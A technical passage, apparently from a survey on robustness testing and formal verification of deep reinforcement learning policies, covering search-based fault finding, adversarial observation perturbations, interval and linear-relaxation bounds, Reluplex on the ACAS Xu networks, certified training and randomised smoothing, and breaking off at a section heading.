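STARLA uses a genetic algorithm that begins with episodes from random starting positions and favours those with low reward, little certainty about the chosen actions, or a high probability of a fault as predicted by a separate model. To combine two episodes, it finds a state in each such that the agent's value for every action is nearly the same in both states, then cuts the episodes there and swaps the ends. It also slightly changes single states, for example by altering the angle of the pole, and runs the agent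 from there. After at most ten generations, it replays the most promising episodes to check that the agent produces them.

With a budget of 5,441 episodes in Cart-Pole, STARLA found 2,367 faulty episodes on average and random testing found 1,789. In Mountain Car, with 2,948 episodes, the figures were 466 and 390. These budgets exclude the random episodes that start the search. Including them reduces STARLA's advantage from 32% to 25% in Cart-Pole and from 19% to 11% in Mountain Car.

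The gain is real but modest, and faults in these agents were easy to find. Random testing already found one in about a third of its Cart-Pole episodes, so the experiment can't show how well the search would do on an agent that fails once in a million runs. The replay also resembles an attack, because it can change what the agent observes. If the agent departs from the planned episode, STARLA replaces its observation with the similar one from the plan and checks whether the agent then takes the planned action. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this on the grounds that real sensors are imperfect, but some of the faults may depend on a slightly wrong observation. The fault counts also can't be used to estimate how often the agent fails in use, because the search is designed to favour failures. An estimate with a statistical guarantee requires random samples from a known distribution.

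### Robust to small changes, fragile to others

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered Atari screens in ways that require no knowledge of the policy: blurring, small rotations, shifts of a pixel or two, a slight change of perspective, compression artefacts, and different brightness and contrast. She compared ordinary agents with agents trained to resist small perturbations, using either SA-DDQN, the Atari counterpart of SA-PPO, or RADIAL. RADIAL is a form of certified training, which uses computed bounds on the network's outputs to discourage harmful changes of action.

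She measured impact on a scale from 0, for no loss, to 1, for a fall to the minimum score. She tested the two robust methods on six kinds of change in each of two games, BankHeist and Pong. Impact was above 0.8 in 23 of the 24 results. The exception was SA-DDQN on blurred BankHeist screens, at 0.003. Shifting the BankHeist screen by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 1.0 on both methods.

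Korkmaz goes further and concludes that ordinary agents are more robust than the specially trained ones. Those 24 results don't support this, because the ordinary agents did just as badly, with every impact above 0.96. Her evidence comes instead from varying the strength of the changes. For example, raising the brightness setting by 3.1 to 20 ruined the specially trained agent's performance and barely affected the ordinary one's.

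In the earlier paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) computed one perturbation from an ordinary agent on a single screen of the game CrazyClimber, then added it to every screen that SA-DDQN agents saw in other games. Performance fell by 54.6% in RoadRunner and 65.9% in Pong, while random noise of the same size reduced it by about 2%. She limited the perturbation's overall size (its ℓ₂ norm), whereas budgets for such agents usually limit the change to each pixel. The result therefore does not show that the agents fail within the budget they were trained for.

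That is also the main reply to the 2023 paper. SA-DDQN and RADIAL train an agent to withstand perturbations within ε, and their designers did not promise robustness to rotated or shifted screens. When a white ball on a dark background moves by one pixel, the pixels at its edge change by almost the full range from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues treat an ε of 3/255, or about 0.012, as large for Atari agents, so a one-pixel shift far exceeds it even though the shift looks slight.

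The reply defends the methods but not the choice of budget. Korkmaz argues more broadly that a limit on each pixel poorly measures what people notice. On a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity, blurring a Pong screen changed it by 0.035 and an optimised attack by 0.613. But in BankHeist, blurring changed the screen more than the attack did (0.167 against 0.066), so natural changes are not always less visible. The reply also leaves open whether training for one budget makes an agent worse outside it, as her brightness results suggest.

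Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, offer some evidence in the other direction. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup, and altered the kitchen before play by adding up to three items, such as an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Every altered kitchen could also arise in normal play. In one of the six layouts, ordinary agents scored 549.5 in the standard kitchen, 23.5 with randomly placed items and 4.9 with items placed to hurt performance. Agents trained with RADIAL scored 303.5, 39.7 and 25.3 in the same three conditions.

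Under the deliberate placements, RADIAL agents scored higher than the ordinary agents in five of the six layouts, though they scored lower in every standard kitchen. Wang and Liu still judge training for norm-bounded perturbations unsuitable for this problem. Their own method, which trains agents on altered kitchens, raised the score under attack in the same layout to 247.8. Training for a small ε seems to help with some other kinds of change and hurt with others, so each kind needs its own test.

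### Upper and lower bounds

Let V* be the lowest expected return that any attacker can force on a policy within a given budget. Every actual attack leaves the policy with some return V_attack, which can't be lower than V*. A sound proof establishes a return V_proof that no attacker can push the policy below. Therefore

V_proof ≤ V* ≤ V_attack

A policy's true robustness lies between the upper bound given by an attack and the lower bound given by a proof. Better attacks lower the upper bound, and tighter proofs raise the lower bound. In practice, V_attack is an average over a limited number of episodes, so the upper bound also has some sampling error.

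Proofs and attacks also bound the size of the perturbation a policy can tolerate. Suppose a verifier proves that the Turtlebot keeps turning away from a wall for every sensor error up to 0.02 metres, and an attack with an error of 0.05 metres makes it drive forward. The largest error it tolerates is then at least 0.02 metres and less than 0.05. These two results aren't enough to tell whether the gap comes from a conservative proof or a weak attack. A better attack lowered the upper bound on the SA-PPO agent's worst-case reward on Ant by 3,807 points, so a wide gap is not necessarily due to the verifier.

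The two bounds enclose the same quantity only if they concern the same policy, starting states, norm and ε. For example, a Pong agent can provably keep its action under any change of up to 1/255 per pixel and still lose every point in a test on a rotated screen.

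## Proving a property of a single decision

To raise the lower bound on a policy's robustness, a verifier needs a proof that covers every observation within the budget. For a single decision, it can construct this proof from the network's weights, without a simulator or a model of the environment.

### A policy small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a robot has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and chooses between turning and driving forward. Its network computes

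turn = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5 and forward = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and the robot turns whenever the margin between the two outputs is positive:

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.5

At the observation (1, 0), both ReLUs output 1, so m is 1.5 and the robot turns. Sensor error may shift each input by up to ε. The question is how large ε can get before the robot might drive forward.

This example can be solved by hand. The second ReLU's input exceeds the first's by (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which is at most 2ε, so its output can exceed the first's by at most 2ε. The smallest margin is therefore 1.5 − 2ε, reached at the point (1 + ε, −ε), and the true limit is ε = 0.75. This approach is not feasible for a network with hundreds of ReLUs in several layers, but knowing the exact answer here shows how far each general method falls short of it.

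A policy with more than two actions has one margin for each alternative to the chosen action. Everett treats verification as minimising each of these margins separately. If every minimum is positive, the chosen action cannot change.

### Intervals

Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. The simplest sets are intervals, and Landers and Doryab give the two rules that a ReLU network needs. For a weighted sum, the lower end of the output interval is the sum of each term's smallest possible value, and the upper end is the sum of each term's largest. For a ReLU, or any other function that never decreases, the ends of the output interval are the function's values at the ends of the input interval.

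With ε at 0.3, x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and x₂ between −0.3 and 0.3. Both sums inside the ReLUs then lie between 0.4 and 1.6, and the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The margin is at least 0.4 − 1.6 + 1.5 = 0.3, which proves that the robot turns. For any ε up to 0.5 the same calculation gives

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) − (1 + 2ε) + 1.5 = 1.5 − 4ε

This is positive only for ε below 0.375, half the true limit.

The individual ranges are exact in this network. At ε = 0.4, the turn output runs from 1.7 to 3.3 and the forward output from 0.2 to 1.8. These ranges overlap, but the robot never drives forward, because no single input puts both outputs in the overlap. When forward is at 1.8, turn is at 2.5, and when turn is at 1.7, forward is at 1.0. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, make the general point that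 even exact bounds on each output may not determine which action a policy chooses.

In deeper networks the individual ranges become loose as well. In one test by Corsi and colleagues, an output varied by 0.0091 across ten million sampled inputs. Neurify, a verifier that uses a refined form of interval analysis, could only bound the variation at 11, more than a thousand times as much.

### Reading the verdict

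Let R be the set of outputs that a verifier computes, which contains every real output and possibly some impossible ones, and let Y be the set of forbidden outputs. Three verdicts are possible:

- If R and Y have no point in common, the property holds for every input.
- If R lies entirely inside Y, every input violates the property.
- In all other cases R decides nothing.

In the example, Y is the set m ≤ 0, which counts a tie as a failure. At ε = 0.7, interval analysis bounds m between −0.9 and 3.9. The true range is 0.1 to 2.9, so the policy is safe, but the analysis is inconclusive because R overlaps Y. If the constant in the network were −3 instead of 1.5, R would run from −5.4 to −0.6, entirely inside Y, and the robot would drive forward at every observation in the set.

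Refuting a property normally takes an actual input that violates it. At ε = 0.8, the observation (1.8, −0.8) gives m = −0.1, and this one point refutes the property.

The surveys are a poor guide here. The reachability definition of Marzari and colleagues covers only the second verdict, so the bad input at ε = 0.8 is not a violation under that definition, though it is under their satisfiability definition. Their navigation example is also confusing because Y is the condition that a turn beats driving forward, which is the safe outcome, while the surrounding text uses Y for unsafe outcomes.

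Landers and Doryab use Y for the desired outputs and count the specification as violated whenever R is not inside Y. This rule is correct because they define R as the exact set of outputs. Applying it to an over-approximation would wrongly classify the example policy as violating the specification at ε = 0.7. The safest convention is Everett's, in which a verifier may return yes, no or unsure.

### Linear relaxation

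Intervals fail in the example because they don't capture that both ReLUs depend on the same two inputs. Linear relaxation preserves this dependence by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the neurons before it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues presented the best-known version, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018).

Let z be the input to a ReLU, and suppose that it lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU outputs z exactly, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Only an "unstable" ReLU, with l below zero and u above it, needs an approximation:

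αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

For ε up to 0.5, both ReLUs in the example are stable. The margin is then exactly 2x₂ + 1.5, and linear relaxation gives its true minimum, 1.5 − 2ε. At ε = 0.5, this bound is 0.5, while interval analysis gives −0.5.

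At ε = 0.6 both sums run from −0.2 to 2.2, so both ReLUs are unstable. A lower bound on m needs the lower line for the first ReLU and, because of the minus sign, the upper line for the second. The upper line has slope 2.2/2.4, or 11/12. For the lower line CROWN uses α = 1 when u is at least as far from zero as l, and α = 0 otherwise, so here α is 1:

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) + 1.5 ≈ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ + 1.317

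A linear function is smallest at a corner of the box, here at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = −0.6, where the right-hand side is 0.2. The bound is positive, so the robot turns for every observation within 0.6.

In a network with more layers, the same substitution starts at the output and works back to the input. At each neuron the sign of its accumulated weight determines which of the two lines to use. What remains is a single linear function a·x + b, and its minimum over all inputs within ε of x₀ in the ℓ∞ norm has a closed form:

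a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

The method therefore needs no search. In 2018 it computed bounds for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

At ε = 0.7, linear relaxation fails. Both sums now range from −0.4 to 2.4, the upper line has slope 6/7, and a lower line with slope α = 1 gives a lower bound of −0.1. Any α from 0 to 1 is valid, so a verifier may look for a better one. The best is α = 6/7, which makes the two lines parallel and raises the bound to about −0.04, but this is still too low. Linear relaxation can prove the property for any ε up to about 0.683 with the best slope, and for any ε below 0.667 with α = 1.

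The true minimum at ε = 0.7 is 0.1, so the policy is safe and the relaxation causes the entire shortfall. Everett notes that such relaxations loosen as the input set grows. In the example, the gap between the best linear bound and the true minimum is zero at ε = 0.5, 0.08 at 0.6 and 0.14 at 0.7.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are inconclusive for a case, a verifier can split it into smaller cases and bound each one separately. Branch and bound repeats this until every case has a positive lower bound on the margin or some actual input has a negative margin.

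One place to divide is at a ReLU. At ε = 0.7, take the observations with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 apart from the rest. For these the second ReLU equals x₁ − x₂, and with α = 1 for the first,

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1.5 = 2x₂ + 1.5 ≥ 0.1

For the remaining observations, the second ReLU outputs 0, so m is at least 1.5. Both bounds are positive, which proves the property for ε = 0.7. The same split also gives the exact minimum of m for larger ε, so it proves the property for every ε below 0.75.

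Dividing at the first ReLU would not have worked. In the half where x₁ + x₂ is positive, the second ReLU is as unstable as before and the best bound stays at about −0.04. A poor choice of neuron doubles the work without improving the bound. Marzari and colleagues credit efficient branching rules and tight relaxations for the speed of the best current tools.

| Lower bound on m | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.7 | ε = 0.8 |
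|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Linear relaxation, best α | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| After a split on the second ReLU | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| True minimum | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

A verifier can also divide the inputs. If it halves the range of x₁ four times, into 16 equal slices, plain intervals are enough to prove ε = 0.7, with a lowest bound of 0.0125. This takes 16 quick calculations instead of two slightly slower ones. Corsi and colleagues use this approach, halving one input's range at a time to build a tree of smaller and smaller boxes until each is clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

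Dividing inputs suits a policy like the Turtlebot's, which has nine. It is infeasible for an Atari policy with 28,224 pixel values, because cutting each range once would produce 2²⁸²²⁴ boxes. When dividing at ReLUs, the number of cases depends instead on the number of unstable neurons, which a small ε can keep low even when the policy has many inputs.

α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 verification competition, combines most of these ideas. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it improves the slopes α by gradient ascent, and when it splits a ReLU it feeds the new constraint back into the bound propagation. The two-neuron example did not need that constraint, but in a deep network, knowing that one neuron is active can tighten the bounds on many others.

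### Exact solving

Once a verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear in each piece, and linear programming finds the exact minimum in that piece. A sound verifier that can split all of them when necessary is therefore also complete. The Turtlebot network's 32 hidden neurons allow at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of active and inactive neurons, while 300 hidden neurons allow at most about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Exact solvers are designed to avoid checking most of these combinations.

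Mixed-integer programming leaves the search to a general-purpose optimiser, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, give the usual encoding of a ReLU with input v and output y:

v = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M⁺(1 − z), s ≤ M⁻z, z is 0 or 1

If z is 0, then s must be 0 and y equals v, so the ReLU is active. If z is 1, then y must be 0 and s is the difference between y and v, so the ReLU is inactive. M⁺ and M⁻ limit how far v can go above and below zero. In the example at ε = 0.7, they are 2.4 and 0.4 for both ReLUs. The optimiser minimises y₁ − y₂ + 1.5 and finds the true minimum, 0.1.

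This method is similar to linear relaxation. Optimisers usually begin by letting z take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then simplify to y ≤ (6/7)(v + 0.4), the same upper line as before, and the first bound is again about −0.04. Optimisers then fix z at 0 or 1, which is the same as splitting on the ReLU.

If the limits M⁺ and M⁻ were both 100, the encoding would still be correct, but the first bound would fall to about −49. This is why, for smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds by propagation before calling a mixed-integer solver.

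The other exact approach is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with a solver for arithmetic. A verifier writes the network and the negation of the property as constraints and checks whether any input satisfies them all. General SMT solvers split each ReLU into two cases and can end up enumerating the combinations of these cases.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones splitting each ReLU into its active and inactive cases. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, with steps that correct these violations one ReLU at a time.

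The Reluplex paper gives a small example with one input x and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose sum is the output. Reluplex must determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at 0, which makes the output too low, so it raises the output to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, which doesn't match its output, so Reluplex raises both the ReLU's input and x to 0.5. The second ReLU then receives −0.5 and outputs 0. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

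That search did not split any ReLUs. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues let Reluplex split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

### Why exact verification is hard

No fast method is likely to work for every network, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" can each be set to true or false so that every clause is true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

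Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One ReLU then computes a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The term "not C" is 1 − C. If the network adds up n clauses, its output can reach n only if some assignment makes them all true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

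One gap remains, since a network's inputs can be any real number and half-true variables might cheat. Katz and colleagues added neurons that were supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that those neurons exclude nothing. For a small tolerance t, the input 2t passes the test although it is near neither value. Their replacement computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

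which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that a solution is easy to check. Katz and colleagues used the offending input as the solution, but did not show that it could always be written in few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active as the solution. Given that list, the network is linear, and linear programming can finish the check in polynomial time. The difficulty of verification therefore comes from the number of ReLUs, and for any fixed number of them the problem is easy, however many inputs the network has.

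Simplifying the network in other ways helps little. Sälzer and Lange proved the problem NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

All these constructions use exact weights such as 1 and ½, which training never produces. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proved that the problem stays hard when a little random noise is added to the weights, unlike the problems that slow down the simplex method, which become easy when slightly perturbed. The proof starts with 3-SAT formulas in which either every clause can be true at once or at least a tenth of them always fail. The network's outputs in these two cases differ by an amount that grows with the number of clauses k, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 changes the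 answer with probability at most e^(−k/8). A verifier that ran in polynomial time on average over the noise, whatever the starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT, which complexity theorists generally assume does not exist.

Soltanalian's theorem, like the older ones, concerns the worst-case network, so it rules out only a guarantee that covers every network. He does not suggest that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

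Policies with memory are harder to verify. Recurrent networks can run for any number of steps, and no algorithm can determine for every such network whether some input sequence leads to a given kind of output. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), covers this undecidability result. Fixing the number of steps in advance makes the question decidable, because the network then unrolls into an ordinary one without loops.

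### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 networks of the ACAS Xu prototype. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two other quantities, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advice, determine which of the 45 networks to use. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

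Existing solvers mostly failed on networks of this size. With four hours for each of eight very simple properties, two SMT solvers solved none and two others solved two each. The optimiser Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest, apparently whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one.

The main experiment used ten properties that mattered for the aircraft, some of them on many networks. Of the 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. These are some of the results:

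| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
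| With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The property in the last row produced the most useful counterexample. It confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original design that engineers had already noticed in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations in the second row arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this behavior was acceptable and the requirement was wrong, so they left the networks unchanged.

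Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five arbitrary inputs, using the ℓ∞ norm. For two of them, the network's advice was stable within 0.025 but not within 0.05. For the other three, it was still stable at 0.1. Proofs took much longer as the budget grew. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1. This growth is expected, because a larger budget makes more ReLUs unstable, as in the two-neuron example.

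Each of these proofs covers the neighbourhood of one input. To cover all inputs at once, Katz and colleagues placed two copies of a network side by side and checked whether similar inputs always produce similar scores. This method doubles the number of ReLUs and no longer restricts the search to a small region, and it worked only on small networks.

Reluplex computes with rounded numbers, and its designers acknowledge that it therefore does not guarantee soundness. The properties are also all open-loop, so proving them does not show that the aircraft stay apart.

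### A compressed table as a test case

The ACAS Xu networks became the standard example for policy verification, and competitors in 2026 still ran their tools on them. These networks learned from a precomputed table of advice rather than by trial and error. Engineers computed the table by solving a Markov decision process with incomplete observations. It took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained the networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

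For verification, the networks count as policies because they map observations to actions. They are reinforcement learning policies only in a loose sense, because the sequential decision problem was solved first and the networks then learned to imitate the solution.

This difference affects how far the results apply to other policies. Anyone can compare an ACAS Xu network's advice with the table, which is how Katz and colleagues could tell that one counterexample was a real error. A policy trained by trial and error, such as the Turtlebot's, has no such table, so a person has to supply every requirement.

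A tool's speed on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks is also weak evidence of its speed on a policy trained by reinforcement learning, even one of the same size. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, many tools took similar amounts of time on an ACAS Xu property, but their times diverged on a set of policies from reinforcement learning tasks.

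## Guaranteeing the action and the return under perturbed observations

A verifier may prove that no sensor error within ε changes the Turtlebot's action at one observation. But the robot makes many decisions on its way to the target, and an attacker may interfere with each of them, so a guarantee on the return has to cover them all together.

### The state-adversarial model

Zhang and colleagues extend the Markov decision process with a set B(s) of observations that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. In their experiments, B(s) contains every point within ε of s in the ℓ∞ norm.

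For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value Ṽ of each state satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) Ṽ(s′)]

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to Ṽ. If a table can hold all the states, this gives the exact worst case, so the return that can be proven equals the return under the strongest attack. For a robot with continuous sensor readings, the calculation is infeasible, so the methods below compute bounds instead.

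Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 point for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With γ at 0.99, the best policy moves out of state 1 and then stays put, for a return of 100 from any start. If the adversary can make any state look like any other, it can make this policy choose wrongly every time, and the return is 0. An agent that chooses between the two actions with equal probability earns 50 with or without the adversary. An agent that always stays earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1.

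In this example, no policy is best from every starting state, although an ordinary Markov decision process of this kind always has such a policy. The coin-flipping policy is perfectly robust, but only because it ignores its observations.

### When stable actions protect the whole run

Suppose an agent completes an episode without interference, and a verifier then proves that no perturbation within ε would have changed any of its actions. If the episode is replayed with an adversary, the first action is the same, so the second state is the same, and so on to the end. The return is therefore unchanged.

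This argument requires a certificate for every decision in the episode and an environment that responds exactly as before. If chance plays a part, the certificates must cover every state it could lead to.

A single uncertified action is enough to lose the guarantee for the rest of the run. If the adversary can change the robot's fortieth action, the robot may enter a part of the room that it never visited in the clean run, where none of its actions have been checked. Certifying 99% of an agent's actions therefore does not guarantee 99% of its return.

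Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that is less strict. The loss of value is at most α times the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause in any state, where

α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest absolute reward

With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, although no return can exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if perturbations shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. For a deterministic policy the change is either 0 or 1, so the bound on the loss is either zero or too large to be useful. Its main use is to justify penalising changes of action during training.

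### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing a robot's action when a decision has no certificate. For each action, their method computes a lower bound on the network's value over all states within ε of the observation, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

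Suppose driving forward has a value of 0.9 at the observed reading and turning has a value of 0.7, but within ε of that reading the value of driving forward could be as low as 0.1, while the value of turning is at least 0.5. An ordinary deep Q-network would drive forward, but this method turns because turning has the higher lower bound. The true state is within ε of the observation, so the lower bounds apply to it even though the exact state is unknown.

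The method works on an already trained network and uses a form of linear relaxation fast enough to run between decisions. It also allows a separate ε for each input, which a robot needs because an error of 0.05 metres in a distance is not comparable to an error of 0.05 radians in an angle.

The guarantee applies to the network's estimate of the return. If the network overestimates the return from driving forward everywhere near the observation, the lower bound is also too high. The estimate also assumes the agent follows its usual policy afterwards, so it does not account for attacks at later steps. Everett and colleagues describe their use of the value function as only a first step towards certifying feedback loops.

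### Training a network that bounds can handle

Zhang and colleagues instead changed how a deep Q-network is trained. They added a penalty for each sampled state, based on how far another action's value could rise above the chosen action's when the observation is perturbed by up to ε. The penalty stops falling once the chosen action's value is higher by a small margin everywhere in that range.

They computed the penalty in two ways, with a gradient attack and with linear relaxation. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes with ε at 1/255 per pixel:

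| Game | Attack-based penalty: clean score | Attack-based penalty: under attack | Bound-based penalty: clean score | Bound-based penalty: under attack | Bound-based penalty: certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

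None of the actions of the agents trained with the attack-based penalty could be certified, even those of the Pong agent, which still won by 21 points under attack. Loose bounds may be the only reason the Pong agent's actions couldn't be certified. Training with bounds produces a network on which those bounds are tight, but it can lower performance somewhat. In Freeway, an ordinary agent scored 34.0 without an attack.

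In Pong, certificates cover every action in the tested games, so the agent's return in those games is guaranteed. In BankHeist, about one decision in sixty lacks a certificate, and the guaranteed return is unknown even though the attack barely reduced the agent's return. Zhang and colleagues concluded that certifying a return is impossible for most tasks because the environments are too complex.

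Like RADIAL, this way of training has no model of what happens after an action changes.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces CAROL, which adds such a model. While the agent trains, a second network learns to predict the next state and reward. An abstract interpreter then passes intervals through the adversary, the policy and the model in turn, for a fixed number of steps.

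In their example the state starts at 1, the policy's action equals its observation, and the adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5. Each step earns the sum of state and action, and that sum plus some random noise becomes the next state. Leaving out the noise, which averages zero, two steps go as follows:

| | No adversary | Any adversary |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
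| First reward | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Second state | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Second action | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Second reward | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Return | 6 | 4 to 8 |

The certified return is 4, which is also the true worst case. The adversary reaches it by shifting both observations down by 0.5. During training, CAROL penalises the difference between the ordinary return and this lower bound. In this example, the difference is 2.

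The certificate depends on the accuracy of the learned model. Yang and colleagues assume that the model's error stays within a known limit with probability 1 − δ at each step, and they widen the intervals by that limit. To cover cases where the error exceeds the limit, they subtract a term proportional to 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ for T steps. With δ at 0.001, this factor is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.63 after 1,000, so a long run needs a very accurate model. They also subtract a term for sampling error, because the method averages over random starting states and noise.

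On four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), CAROL's policies had much higher certified returns than policies trained with two earlier robust methods, and did about as well under actual attacks. Unlike the method of Everett and colleagues, CAROL handles continuous actions such as motor torques.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing averages the network's outputs over many copies of the observation, each with random noise added. If the observation shifts slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one, so the average cannot change much. The method needs no bounds on individual neurons.

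Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied this to deep Q-networks. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every input. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averaged action values, rescaled so that the network's lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1. The best action then stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) of up to

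r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof uses the fact that a perturbation of size d changes σΦ⁻¹(q) by at most d for each action. The perturbation can lower this value by at most d for the best action and raise it by at most d for the runner-up, so the two actions cannot swap ranks while 2d is smaller than the gap between their values.

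With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, the two inverse values are 0.842 and 0.253, and r is about 0.029. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly, can change each of the Turtlebot's nine inputs by about 0.01, but each of the 28,224 pixel values in a typical Atari input by less than 0.0002.

No one can compute the averages exactly, so Wu and colleagues estimate them from random samples and allow for the error. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence in each estimate, the allowance is 0.012. Lowering q₁ and raising q₂ by that amount reduces the radius to about 0.026. With 100 samples, the allowance is 0.12 and the two ranges overlap, so there is no certificate. Each decision also has a small chance of error, and these chances add up over a run.

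The certificate applies only to the smoothed policy, which acts on the averaged values. The original network has no guarantee and may choose a different action even on a clean observation. Running the smoothed policy also requires evaluating the network many times per decision.

More noise increases the factor σ but makes actions harder to distinguish. Wu and colleagues found that Freeway agents tolerated σ up to 1.0, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited most Pong agents. Of the nine training methods they compared, RADIAL gave the largest radii on Freeway, and Zhang and colleagues' bound-based training gave the largest on Pong.

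### From one action to the return

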